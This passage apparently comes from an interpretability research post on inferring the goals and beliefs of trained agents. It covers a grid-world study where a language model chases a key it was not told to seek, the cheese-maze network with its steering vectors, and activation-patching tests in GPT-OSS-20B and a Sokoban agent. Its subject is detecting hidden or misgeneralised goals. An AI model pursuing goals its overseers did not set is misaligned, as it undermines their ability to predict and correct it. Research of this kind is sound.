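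The prompt told the model its goal, so the study measured how well the model pursued a known goal, not whether the method could discover an unknown one. Even so, the prompt didn't fully describe the model's behaviour. In grids with a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

To choose between goals on the cheese network with the same method, researchers would have to decode the positions of the mouse, walls and cheese, work out which moves would serve each candidate goal on that map, and see which goal best predicts the mouse's moves. If the decoded map showed the cheese in the right place but the mouse walked past the turning, a failure to locate the cheese would be an unlikely explanation. The result would still have to beat 82.4%.

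The Sokoban agent could be used to test the method's interventions, which copy activations from altered grids into the network. When Arghal and colleagues did this in GPT-OSS-20B, the model's choices changed only if they replaced the activations at every layer at once. Direct edits to the box channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban agent usually work. If copying activations failed in that agent too, the likely problem would be the method. If it worked, the language model probably spreads the same kind of information over more layers.

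The cheese network also provides a test of whether the method can tell beliefs from goals. Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the network, while adding the corner vector seems to make the corner more attractive. If both interpretations are right, subtracting the cheese vector should remove the cheese from the decoded map. Adding the corner vector should leave the cheese in place on the map and change only the mouse's choice at the fork.
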